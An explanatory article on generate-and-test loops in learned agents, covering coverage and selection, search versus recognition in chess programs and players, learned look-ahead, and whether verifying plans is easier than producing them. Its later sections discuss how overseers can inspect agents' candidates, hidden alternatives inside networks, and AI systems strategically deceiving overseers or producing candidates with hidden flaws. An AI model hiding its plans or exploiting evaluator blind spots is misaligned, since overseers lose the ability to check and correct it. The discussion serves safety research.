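# How reliable are generate-and-test loops in learned agents? Proposing, selecting and checking actions and plans

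## What is a generate-and-test loop, and where do learned agents use one?

Generate-and-test is one of the oldest problem-solving methods in artificial intelligence. One process proposes possible solutions and another checks them until one passes. For example, a program can find the divisors of 91 by trying every whole number from 1 to 91 and keeping those that leave no remainder. Many current AI systems use the same method, but neural networks now do much of the proposing and checking, and nobody has written down the rules they use for either. A language model working as a software agent, for instance, may draft eight terminal commands and pass them to a second model, which picks one to run.

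A generate-and-test system has a *generator*, which proposes *candidates* such as chess moves, commands, finished programs or plans. An *evaluator* scores the candidates, or accepts or rejects them. Papers also call evaluators verifiers, graders, judges, critics or reward models, and they use these terms loosely. A "verifier" can be a proof checker or a language model that outputs a rating. A *selection rule* uses the scores to choose a candidate. Learned agents usually use *best-of-N*, which draws N candidates and takes the one with the highest score. The score is only a stand-in for a candidate's *true value*, which is how good it is by the standard the designers care about. For example, a software patch can pass every test in the suite and still break the program for its users.

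To state a problem, according to Newell and Simon (1976) in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, is to designate a test for solutions and a generator of potential ones. People have a problem when they know what would count as success but cannot immediately produce it. In chess, for example, anyone can check for checkmate, but as they put it, "Move generators there are; winning move generators there are not." So players and programs generate alternatives and rate them with "approximate, and often erroneous, measures". Most learned agents also lack a generator that produces only good actions, so they have to choose among candidates using imperfect ratings.

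Finding the best solution is also harder than finding one that works. Bennett and Dietterich's *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* illustrates the easier case with a combination safe. The person turning the dial is the generator, the safe is the test, and the search ends when the safe opens. When the task is to find the best solution, testing a candidate on its own can't show that nothing better exists. In the paper's basic scheme for this case, the generator must provide the full set of possible solutions along with its proposed best one. Best-of-N doesn't require the full set, and picks the highest-scoring of only the N candidates generated.

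### From enumeration to a learned generator

Trying every candidate is practical for finding the divisors of 91, but for very few other problems. A game with b legal moves per turn and a length of d turns has roughly b^d possible sequences of moves. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, gives b as about 35 and d as about 80 for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. The chess total has 124 digits and the Go total has 360. Text has the same problem, since twenty word-pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10^100 commands, nearly all of them gibberish.

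Newell and Simon warned against relying on faster computers, because exponential growth in the number of candidates outruns them. They proposed making the generator more selective instead. To solve AX + B = CX + D, a crude generator tries one number after another, while a better one rearranges the terms to get the answer directly. This only works if the problem has a pattern to exploit. If solutions were scattered at random among the candidates, no generator could beat another except by luck. In most domains, nobody can state the pattern as explicitly as the rules of algebra, so a learned generator picks it up from examples.

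AlphaGo did this with two networks, a *policy network* as the generator and a *value network* as the evaluator. The policy network narrows the search by taking a board position and outputting a probability for each legal move. It learned from 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time on positions outside its training data. The value network takes a position and outputs a single number, the expected result of the game. This shortens the search because the program doesn't have to play every line to the end.

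*Tree search* connects them. AlphaGo's version, Monte Carlo tree search, grows a tree of possible continuations by repeating a cycle. The program walks down the tree from the current position, at each step taking the move with the highest score, which is the average value found beneath that move so far plus a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the policy network's probability for the move divided by one plus the move's visit count, so it steers the search towards plausible moves and shrinks as visits accumulate. At the edge of the tree, the program adds a new position, estimates its value by averaging the value network's output with the result of one quick playout under a cruder policy, and updates the averages along the whole path. When the search ends, it plays the most visited move. The search mostly serves evaluation, since the legal moves are already known and the program needs to find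 out which of them is good. Newell and Simon had already made this point about chess programs.

The AlphaGo team also had a second policy network, which was trained further by self-play. It won more than 80% of games against the original when neither used search. Inside the search, however, the original network gave better results. The team guessed that this was because human players choose a diverse set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A generator that proposes varied candidates can be more useful to a search than one that makes a better first guess.

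In *reinforcement learning*, the family of methods in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, the pair are called the *actor* and the *critic*. The actor is the policy that chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from an action. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a language-model agent receives a reward of 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, with no discount for delay, the critic estimates the probability that the agent will eventually solve the task after taking that action.

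### The three places where the loop occurs

Selection can happen among single actions, among whole attempts at a task, or during an agent's training. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) use all three in *Agent-Editing World Model*. Their system judges each proposed action and rewrites the unproductive ones. They compare it with an agent that draws three actions at every turn and executes one, and with an agent that makes up to three complete attempts and submits one. They then fine-tune an agent on the attempts that passed verification.

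Some agents generate and select candidates at each action. In the version that Bhandari and colleagues study, the generator reads the history of the task so far and drafts N possible next actions. A second model reads the same history and the list of candidates, then returns the index of one action. The agent runs that action, adds its output to the history, and repeats the process. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) compares showing the evaluator the whole list, having it score each command separately, and having it compare commands in pairs, which takes 28 comparisons for eight candidates. With a much stronger model as evaluator, the paper's small terminal agent went from 50% to 68% success. Selecting before execution means that rejected commands never run on the machine, but the evaluator has to predict what each command would do.

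When the loop operates over whole attempts, the agent does the entire task N times and the system keeps one result, so the evaluator can look at what happened in each attempt. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) have a language model rate finished runs on a 20-step scale. They score each run by averaging all the ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, instead of taking only the most likely rating. Ordinary single-rating judging produced ties in 27% of comparisons on a benchmark of terminal tasks, and a tie gives no basis for choosing between runs. A tournament of pairwise comparisons then determines the winner.

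Whole-attempt selection needs N separate copies of the environment. These are easy to set up for a benchmark, but harder to provide on a laptop because, as Bhandari and colleagues object, the user's machine is the only environment. Selection also happens after the attempts finish, so it can't rescue one that went wrong at the third command.

In training, selection changes the generator itself. In *reinforcement learning from a verifier*, the model attempts a task, an automatic check such as a test suite or an answer key determines the reward at the end, and training makes attempts with high reward more likely. Where no automatic check exists, developers can use a *reward model*, which assigns a numerical score to an action or a whole attempt, often after training on examples of good and bad ones. Fine-tuning only on successful attempts, as Sun and colleagues do, is a cruder way to make success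 more likely. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess and shogi, trains on its own search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes one network that outputs both move probabilities and a value. Training moves the value towards the actual results of the games and the probabilities towards the moves that tree search favoured, so the network becomes more likely to propose those moves without search.

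Training with an evaluator builds its judgements, including its mistakes, into the generator, where they remain even if the evaluator is later removed. Using an evaluator only to select among actions or attempts leaves the generator unchanged. Bennett and Dietterich call moving knowledge from the test into the generator *test incorporation*. One evaluator can also do several of these jobs. For example, Kwok and colleagues use theirs both to choose among finished runs and as a reward signal in training.

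### Coverage and correct selection

A generate-and-test loop can fail because the generator produces no good candidate, or because it produces one and the evaluator doesn't select it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *coverage*, the probability that at least one of the N candidates is good, from *precision*, the ability to identify the good ones. Best-of-N selects a correct candidate exactly when the highest-scoring correct candidate scores higher than the highest-scoring incorrect one (*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, 2025).

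If each candidate is good with probability p, and the candidates are independent, then all N are bad with probability (1 − p)^N, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose each candidate has a probability p = 0.2 of being good, and the agent generates N = 10 candidates. Coverage, the chance that at least one is good, is 1 − 0.8^10, or 0.89. If the evaluator picks a good candidate 60% of the time when there is one, overall success is 0.89 × 0.6, or 0.54, compared with 0.2 for a single try and 0.89 with a perfect evaluator. Doubling N to 20 raises coverage to 0.99 but overall success only to 0.59, even if the evaluator's rate stays at 60% with the longer list. Raising that rate to 80%, with N still at 10, increases overall success to 0.71.

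Real coverage tends to be lower than the formula gives, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the generator succeeds 40% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. The average success rate is still 0.2, but ten candidates now give a coverage of only about 0.50. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that with the average success rate held fixed, any variation in success rate across tasks pushes coverage below 1 − (1 − p)^N.

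Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, ran an experiment close to the worked example. They gave a small language model 441 hard geometry problems and drew 16 answers to each. A single answer was right 24.2% of the time. The formula predicts coverage of about 99%, but they measured 68.9%. They selected answers by a vote in which each candidate's weight depended on the evaluator's score, and this got 38.0% of the problems right. So when the right answer was in the pool, the system returned it a little more than half the time.

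The gap can be much wider. Brown and colleagues tested a small 2024 model on a set of mathematics questions. When they increased the number of samples per problem from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Among their methods for picking an answer, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

All of these figures depend on what counts as good. Yue and Qu separately had a stronger model check the reasoning behind correct answers to 195 of the geometry problems, and it found that the given facts supported the reasoning in only 12. Coverage would have been much lower if it had required a valid derivation. Single actions often have no answer key, and Kang and colleagues could only infer that their agent's drafts contained better commands from the agent's higher success rate with a strong evaluator.

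The step from 0.89 to 0.54 also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the evaluator is accurate on the candidates it is given. A hit rate of 60% measured on one generator's output may not carry over to another's. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as generators with 15 as evaluators and found that the errors of stronger generators were harder to detect. Strong models are less likely than weak ones to contradict themselves in ways an evaluator can catch. A developer who upgrades the generator but keeps the evaluator should therefore not expect the 60% to hold.

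The other assumption is that the evaluator's errors are independent of the generator, meaning that the evaluator is no more likely to miss the generator's mistakes than any others. Early evidence is against this, particularly where one model does both jobs. On questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even when its authorship was hidden and after accounting for each model's general leniency. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a similar bias towards accepting wrong answers from models of the same family.

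A verifier's errors can also cluster within a single question. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studied a training method that compares several attempts at the same prompt. It found that, for one small model, eight attempts carried about as much information about the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent ones. If the verifier misjudges one attempt, it will probably misjudge others at the same prompt, so drawing more attempts does little to average out the error.

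## Does intelligent choice come mainly from search or from recognition?

A system can choose well through search or recognition. *Search* generates possible continuations and evaluates where they lead. *Recognition* goes directly from a situation to a promising action, or to a judgement of the situation. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about which of the two makes a strong chess player. Researchers can now turn off a chess program's search and measure how well it plays without it.

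A generate-and-test loop can do more for an agent if competence comes mostly from search, because a mediocre generator will then do well given enough candidates and a decent evaluator. If competence comes mostly from recognition, the loop can only refine what a good generator already produces.

### What masters see and how far they look

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players, including some of the best in the world, to think aloud while they chose a move. In his results, published in 1946, the grandmasters chose better moves than the weaker players, but he found no clear difference in how many positions they examined or how far ahead they looked. The difference he did find was in how well they generated candidate moves. According to *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), masters come up with the right moves to examine, while weaker players spend a lot of time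 on the consequences of bad ones.

Chase and Simon showed chess positions to a master, a strong club player and a beginner for five seconds each, then had them rebuild the positions from memory. With middle-game positions from real games, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master therefore didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon concluded that masters see familiar groups of pieces, or *chunks*, and that this fast perception also brings good moves to mind.

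That experiment had three subjects and measured memory, not the choice of moves. Gobet and Simon studied actual play in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), using matches in which Garry Kasparov played four to eight members of a national team at once. This left him little time to look ahead on any one board, yet his strength was only slightly lower than in tournament games. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet later included four more matches and gave Kasparov's median performance as an Elo rating of 2682. In the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. The middle half of Kasparov's results spanned about 200 points, so the matches could not measure a small loss of strength very precisely.

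### The case for search

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought that this account neglected calculation. He argued that strong players do search deeper, and that de Groot had tested too few people to detect this. He also objected that a pattern on the board can suggest only the next move, whereas chess skill lies in working out what follows. His best evidence came from a 1982 experiment with Reynolds, in which stronger players remembered random positions no better than weaker players did, but still found better moves in them. This is hard to explain if skill depends on familiar patterns, since random positions have none.

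Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, replied that Holding had misread the theory. When a master imagines a move, the new position brings up new patterns, and these suggest further moves. Recognition therefore continues throughout a line of play, which a memory test on the starting position doesn't measure. This is a fair answer to the random-position experiment, but it is also a large concession, because if recognition happens within search, the speed and depth of the search can matter too.

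Chabris and Hearst (2003) tried to measure how much extra thinking time helps top chess players. They compared grandmasters' games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where players had less than 30 seconds a move on average, with games between the same players at about three minutes a move. They used a chess program to count blunders, usually defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best one available. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in fast ones. In fast games played blindfold, without seeing the board, they made 7.63.

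Chabris and Hearst called the drop in quality substantial. Gobet took the same numbers as support for recognition, because the players had lost more than five-sixths of their thinking time and their blunders had risen by only 36.5%, or fewer than two extra blunders per 1,000 moves. He also pointed out that counting blunders misses the small errors that decide many games at this level. Neither side had a theory that predicted the size of the increase in advance, so 36.5% could count as large or small.

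*Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) provides the most direct evidence on search depth. It repeated de Groot's task with 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four skill levels. Masters averaged 2317 Elo and class B players 1699. Each player thought aloud for up to 30 minutes about one of de Groot's original positions.

| Average per player | Masters | Experts | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
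| Mean depth of search, in half-moves | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Positions examined | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Different first moves considered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Minutes spent getting oriented | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

Stronger players do look deeper, as Holding argued, by about 0.6 half-moves (moves by one side) for every 200 Elo points. Charness had found nearly the same slope, 0.5, in 1981 with weaker players. But neither the number of positions examined nor the rate of examining them differed reliably between skill levels. Masters examined 4.8 positions a minute and class B players 3.4. Masters also considered about half as many first moves as class A players and oriented themselves sooner, as the recognition account predicts. Among the strongest players, search may even decrease as skill rises. In a 1990 study by Saariluoma, players of master strength examined 52 positions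 on average, while an international master and a grandmaster examined only 23, and less deeply.

Gobet also checked whether search explained why the better players chose better moves. Elo rating accounted for 29.2% of the variation in move quality, and still accounted for 17.6% after he controlled for search depth and the number of positions searched. Something other than the amount of search was helping the stronger players. Recognition is the obvious candidate, but the experiment didn't measure it and used only one test position.

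One class A player searched 23 half-moves deep, further than any master. Gobet suggests that he couldn't judge the positions he reached, so he kept going until he got to an endgame simple enough to assess. A master would have recognised who stood better much earlier and stopped. Recognition is thus used in both parts of the loop, to propose moves and to evaluate the positions they lead to. This may be why masters don't search vastly more than amateurs, since better proposals make deep search easier but better evaluations make it less necessary.

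Online chess now provides far larger samples. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) started with a network that predicts, without searching, which move a person of a given rating will play. For players rated above 3000 on the website Lichess, the network's 16 most likely moves included the one played 99.7% of the time, though a typical position has only about 30 legal moves. Its top-ranked move was the one played about 60% of the time. Carlson then had the chess engine Stockfish search each of the 16 moves, and trained a second network to re-rank them using the engine's scores. In fast games by players above 3000, this raised the share of correct predictions from 60.1% to 66.1%. The gain was largest where the first network's top-ranked move had a tactical refutation and the player avoided it, so these players do seem to calculate. However, players who secretly used an engine would produce the same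 pattern, and Carlson could exclude only the accounts that Lichess had identified. The study also cannot show that weaker players calculate less, because few positions from games below 2800 had engine scores.

### Turning the search off

Researchers can measure a program's search directly instead of inferring it from what a player says aloud. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small AlphaZero-style program from scratch in two and a half days, on hardware rented for $43.20, then rated the finished program at several levels of search against Stockfish. Without search, the program plays the move to which its network gives the highest probability.

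| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Search adds 1,593 points, half of them from the first 100 searches. Elo has no natural zero, so the 1,658 points for recognition and the 1,593 for search can't be compared as contributions to playing strength. Search also relies on recognition, because each search normally ends with the network judging a new position. A run of 100,000 searches is therefore largely 100,000 of these judgments, organised in a tree. The network in turn learned to make them from roughly 100 billion searches during training.

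The table does help with the argument about Kasparov and the Monaco games. In another of Braun's tests, between 200 and 1,600 searches per move, each doubling added around 81 points. At that rate, cutting search sixfold loses about 210 points, and at the deepest level a tenfold cut loses only 137. So a program that gains nearly 1,600 points from search also loses fairly little when it has less time. If human calculation has similarly diminishing returns, a small loss under time pressure shows only that the last minutes of thought add little, not that a master could manage without looking ahead.

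Braun found that extra search helped most in contested positions with a few serious options. It changed little when the game was already decided or when the program was spreading its search over many moves.

Braun trained a smaller "student" network to copy a larger "teacher" and found that the gap between them widened when both searched more. The student was 176 Elo weaker with 25 searches each and 258 Elo weaker with 250. If search could make up for poor recognition, the gap should have shrunk. The student had copied both the teacher's move probabilities and its evaluations, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of better proposals from that of better judgement. The gap also doesn't keep growing indefinitely, since a different student was about 417 Elo behind the final program at 10,000 searches and 378 behind at 100,000.

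A weaker network can match a stronger one if it searches more. One student network, thirteen times smaller than its teacher, played as well as the teacher when it had 850 searches to the teacher's 64. But it didn't run thirteen times faster in practice, and with equal time it was still 166 points behind. More search also doesn't reliably correct a network's blind spots, as adversarial play against Go programs has shown.

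### Strong chess without look-ahead

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well recognition could choose chess moves after being trained on the results of search. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the winning chances of every legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The program plays by scoring each legal move with the network and picking the one with the best score.

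This agent earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, in games of a few minutes each, but rated 2299 in a tournament against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer several explanations. Human opponents often resign in lost positions, whereas programs play on, and the agent was bad at finishing off games it was winning. Few people on Lichess play against programs, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. The agent also made occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do. This last explanation is the most interesting here, because search is good at finding specific refutations. The 2895 rating is therefore a poor measure of how far recognition can replace search, though 2299 isn't necessarily the agent's "true" rating either.

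Two details complicate the label "searchless". When the agent's five best moves all had winning chances above 99%, the team used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them, to stop the agent from playing indecisively. The agent also generates every legal move and tests each one, though it never looks at the opponent's reply. In effect, it runs best-of-N on the complete list of moves, with a learned evaluator.

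The same tournament tested two other programs with and without search. AlphaZero rated 1777 when it played its policy network's favourite move, 1992 when it used only its value network, and 2470 with 400 searches per move. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design, rated 2292 with its policy network, 2418 with its value network and 2858 with search. Both programs played better with the value network than with the policy network, and best with search. Leela's value network alone rated only 52 points below AlphaZero with search, so better recognition can nearly make up for a lack of search. But adding search to the same network still raised each program's rating by at least 440 points.

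In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski examined the 6,840 puzzle positions where a strong Leela network, playing without search, chose a wrong move. In 71% of them, the winning move was the network's second choice, so it had effectively generated the right candidate but ranked it slightly too low.

They then trained the network further by having it play against itself, still without search. Their two best versions corrected 29% of the errors where the winning move had ranked second, 11% of those where it had ranked third, and none where it had ranked sixth or lower. The new versions also fixed about 41% of the errors where the network had given the winning move a probability above 0.3, but none of the 390 where it had given less than 0.05. This kind of training can reward only the moves that the network tries, so the evaluator's feedback almost never reinforces a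 move that the network almost never plays. The 0.05 threshold is specific to this experiment, which ran for only about 2,000 training steps and deliberately kept the network close to its starting point.

Puzzle accuracy was also a poor guide to playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network directly on puzzle solutions, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo. Unlike puzzles, most positions in a game don't contain a winning move.

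### Look-ahead inside a network

A network that chooses a move in one pass might still be looking ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for evidence of this in another Leela network. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not, because these were the most likely to need look-ahead.

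If the network takes its second move into account when choosing its first, it should store information about that second move somewhere. The team guessed that this information would be on the square where the piece would land, because the network keeps a separate set of internal values for each square of the board. To test this, they ran the network on a puzzle and replaced the values for one square with values from a slightly altered puzzle. Doing this to the second move's landing square, in a middle layer, had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Altering even the most sensitive of the unrelated squares had a much smaller effect. The team also found a component that carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's square. Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small model that reads a network's internal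 values, to predict where the second move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. It's weaker evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. They also chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, so the 92% doesn't measure the share of ordinary positions in which the network plans.

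### Will trained systems contain a general-purpose planner?

One argument in AI alignment research is that systems trained on varied tasks will tend to develop *general-purpose search*, an internal process that takes in almost any goal and returns a plan for it. This is a more ambitious claim than look-ahead in chess. The argument starts from how people plan. Someone organising a dinner for eight finds a free date, then a dish that suits the vegetarian, and leaves the shopping until later, rather than imagining hundreds of complete evenings and scoring them. They work from the tightest constraint and split the problem into smaller ones. Each smaller problem is itself a planning problem, so one process that accepts any goal can handle all of them by calling itself.

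The shortcuts that make this efficient also carry over between goals. For example, a busy person should settle the date first whether they are planning a dinner or a holiday. According to the same argument, training favours compact solutions because they need fewer of a network's parameters and are easier to find. One reusable planner is more compact than a separate routine for every task. Such a planner would be *retargetable*, meaning that it could be given a different goal and would produce a plan for it.

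Sceptics can reply that intelligent choice depends mostly on proposing good candidates. Picking the best of 1,000 drafts narrows the 10^100 possible commands from the previous section by a factor of only 10^3, so the process that proposes the drafts has to supply the other factor of 10^97. In chess, the rules narrow the options to about 30 legal moves and specify exactly what position each move produces. Chess therefore makes search look more effective than it would be in most of an agent's work, where there is no short list of options or perfect simulator.

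The arithmetic somewhat exaggerates the point. Even a crude generator avoids gibberish, and the last factor of 1,000 may separate a working command from one that deletes the wrong folder. A search that selects at every step also narrows the field much faster than one that compares finished drafts. Choosing among eight options at each of twenty steps narrows it by a factor of about 10^18.

The two sides partly agree, because the planner in the argument also rules out most options before it has a complete plan to evaluate. They disagree about whether the knowledge it uses to do this is general or a collection of domain-specific habits. The chess results don't settle this. Leela's look-ahead shows that training can produce planning-like computation without anyone building it in, which supports the argument's first step. But a chess network is trained for the same goal in every game, so training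 never rewards the ability to pursue different goals. The network that improved at puzzles and got worse at chess looks more like a bundle of specialised skills than a single planner, although the puzzle training may have damaged other things it needed to play well.

Language-model agents are a fairer test because people give them many kinds of goals in plain words. Their flexibility is consistent with the argument for general-purpose search, but a very large stock of learned routines would also produce it, and only examining the agents' internals could distinguish the two. For now, the evidence supports learned look-ahead in a narrow domain. General-purpose search remains a reasonable guess about systems that nobody has examined in the same detail.

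### What an overseer can inspect

The two accounts have different implications for safety, because explicit search leaves a record of the options. An overseer of the terminal agents described earlier can read all eight draft commands before any of them runs, see which one the evaluator ranked highest, and strike one out. The developers can also replace the evaluator without retraining the generator. When an agent chooses by recognition, the overseer sees only the chosen command, and any alternatives inside the network are not recorded.

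Chess provides an example of such hidden candidates. Miłosz and colleagues describe work by Sandmann and colleagues (2025) on a smaller Leela-type network, which often computed the winning move in its middle layers and then overrode it with a safer one in the last layer. The move played therefore didn't reveal that the network had found the win. Sandmann's team reversed most of these overrides by intervening on the network's internal values. The probe built by Jenner and colleagues also shows that outsiders can sometimes read a plan before the system acts on it.

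But both methods benefited from knowledge that an overseer checking an agent's plan for a company's servers would lack. The researchers already knew the best line of play in each puzzle, and because Leela stores information square by square, they had a good idea where to look for it. Jenner and colleagues suggest chess networks as a safe place to study *learned optimisation*, in which training produces a system that runs an optimisation process of its own. If such a process were retargetable, developers might be able to find its goal and correct it. If they failed to notice that the goal was wrong, the system would use all of its planning ability to pursue it.

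Explicit search is easier to inspect, but it isn't transparent. Nobody can read 100,000 searches per move, and a network produces the values in the tree by recognition, without any explanation. A list of candidates also doesn't show what the generator left out. If an agent drafts eight ways to free up disk space and all eight delete files, the overseer can reject them but can't tell from the list that the agent could have asked for a bigger disk.

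Training can also turn visible search into recognition hidden inside a network, as it does when AlphaZero learns from its own search. Developers who train an agent on the choices its search makes can get similar decisions faster and with less computation, but if they then drop the search, they also lose the list of alternatives it considered.

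## When is judging a plan easier than producing one?

A generate-and-test loop improves on its generator only if the evaluator can tell good candidates from bad ones. Suppose a generator succeeds 20% of the time, and the system keeps drawing candidates until the evaluator accepts one. If the evaluator accepts 90% of good candidates and 30% of bad ones, out of 100 candidates it accepts 18 good ones and 24 bad ones, so an accepted candidate is good 43% of the time. If it accepted 30% of both kinds, that figure would stay at 20% however many candidates the system drew.

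Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this improvement, here 23 percentage points, the *generation-verification gap*. They define it as the average true value of the candidates after the evaluator has filtered them, minus the average before. When candidates are simply good or bad, it equals the "verifier gain" of *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, which works out as

gain = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) − p,

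where p is the share of candidates that are good, t is the share of good ones the evaluator accepts, and f is the share of bad ones it accepts. The gain is positive exactly when t is larger than f. The evaluator's overall accuracy is a poor guide to it. In the example, an evaluator that rejected everything would be right 80% of the time and would never select a candidate.

### Problems that are quick to check

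Many people expect judging a plan to be much easier than producing one because so many puzzles are easier to check than to solve. Solving a sudoku can take dozens of attempts, while checking a finished one only requires looking at each row, column and box. Roughly, *NP* is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and *P* is the class of problems it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems can be checked quickly but not solved quickly.

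This doesn't show that every plan is easy to check, because NP contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Checking that a plan works is often quick. If a command is supposed to free ten gigabytes by deleting files, an overseer can run it on a copy of the machine and look at the disk. It is harder to confirm that the plan has no bad consequences anywhere. One broken program is enough to show that it does, but confirming that it doesn't means ruling out damage to everything that reads the deleted files, including a backup job that runs next month. Similarly, anyone can check that a chess move gives checkmate, but to check that a move is safe, a player needs an answer to every reply, and then to every reply after that.

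Computability theory provides an extreme counterexample to the idea that checking is always easier than producing. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops. Defenders reply that an evaluator doesn't have to judge every program. It can accept those that obviously stop, such as programs without loops, and send the rest back. This loses some good candidates, but it works unless the generator submits a program that looks fine and isn't. The counterexample therefore matters most when something favours candidates with hidden flaws, such as a dishonest author or a long search for whatever the evaluator will approve.

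### The disagreement over delegation

Alignment researchers care about this question because some of them hope to have AI systems do safety research and people check the results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, argued that people could not check such work. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in 2022, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, that in practical research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gave little argument for this but appealed to familiar experience. Reviewers can judge papers they couldn't have written, and customers who can't program can tell whether software is useful to them.

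In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do, and of tasks that are not. A team of engineers needs years to build a website like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly tell whether it works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, while finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei adds that preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key or a thorough set of software tests takes effort to prepare, but it then makes any number of candidates easy to check.

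Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists what makes a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check correlates closely with the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked. "Do this without causing harm" falls short on most of these criteria. So does the Instagram example if the layperson also has to check that the site is secure.

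John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagreed with Christiano in a 2024 post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He writes that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed but would have paid to fix. Since buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He expects safety research delegated to AI to have unnoticed flaws too, because the people delegating it don't know what to look for.

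One reply to the post was that it shows only that verification isn't *easy*, whereas Christiano claims that it is *easier than generation*. Someone disappointed with a refrigerator would still do far worse building one. That reply works for refrigerators, but Wentworth argues that for safety, a single property is enough to cause trouble if people's survival depends on it and they can't check it. His examples include whether a system is strategically deceiving its overseers. In such a case, it helps little that checking would still be easier than building the system.

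How well people can check software depends partly on the help they have. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike imagines a language model that writes an entire code base. People would miss many of its subtle bugs. But if a second model points out a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it. If the bug is a security hole, the second model can show that it is real by carrying out the attack on a test copy.

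In Wentworth's case, a contractor sends back a large chunk of code, and he wants to know whether it does what he wants and has no security holes. He could in principle use software that proves such things, but he says that stating what he wants in the software's formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code, even if he knows exactly what he wants.

In Leike's example, one demonstration can confirm that something is a bug, but Wentworth wants to know that there are no bugs. Running Leike's second model until it finds no more bugs wouldn't rule out bugs that it can't detect. This check is still good enough for most work, because people can repair what they missed, and Christiano's view fits such work well. For an action that nobody can undo, there must also be independent reason to think that the second model finds the kinds of flaw that the first one produces.

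### How large is the gap in language models?

Song and colleagues measured the gap by having models check their own answers. They used models from 2023 and 2024 that had not been trained as assistants. Each model gave 128 answers to every question, rated each answer once, and kept those it rated highly. The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen-2 on trivia questions and four-by-four sudokus.

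| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: answers correct | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Trivia: gap, in points | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sudoku: answers correct | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Sudoku: gap, in points | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

Sudoku solutions are easier to check than to produce, but only the largest model benefited from checking, with accuracy rising from 9% to 26%. The smaller models apparently couldn't check solutions reliably. On trivia, the gap between checking and answering was close to zero at every model size, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either.

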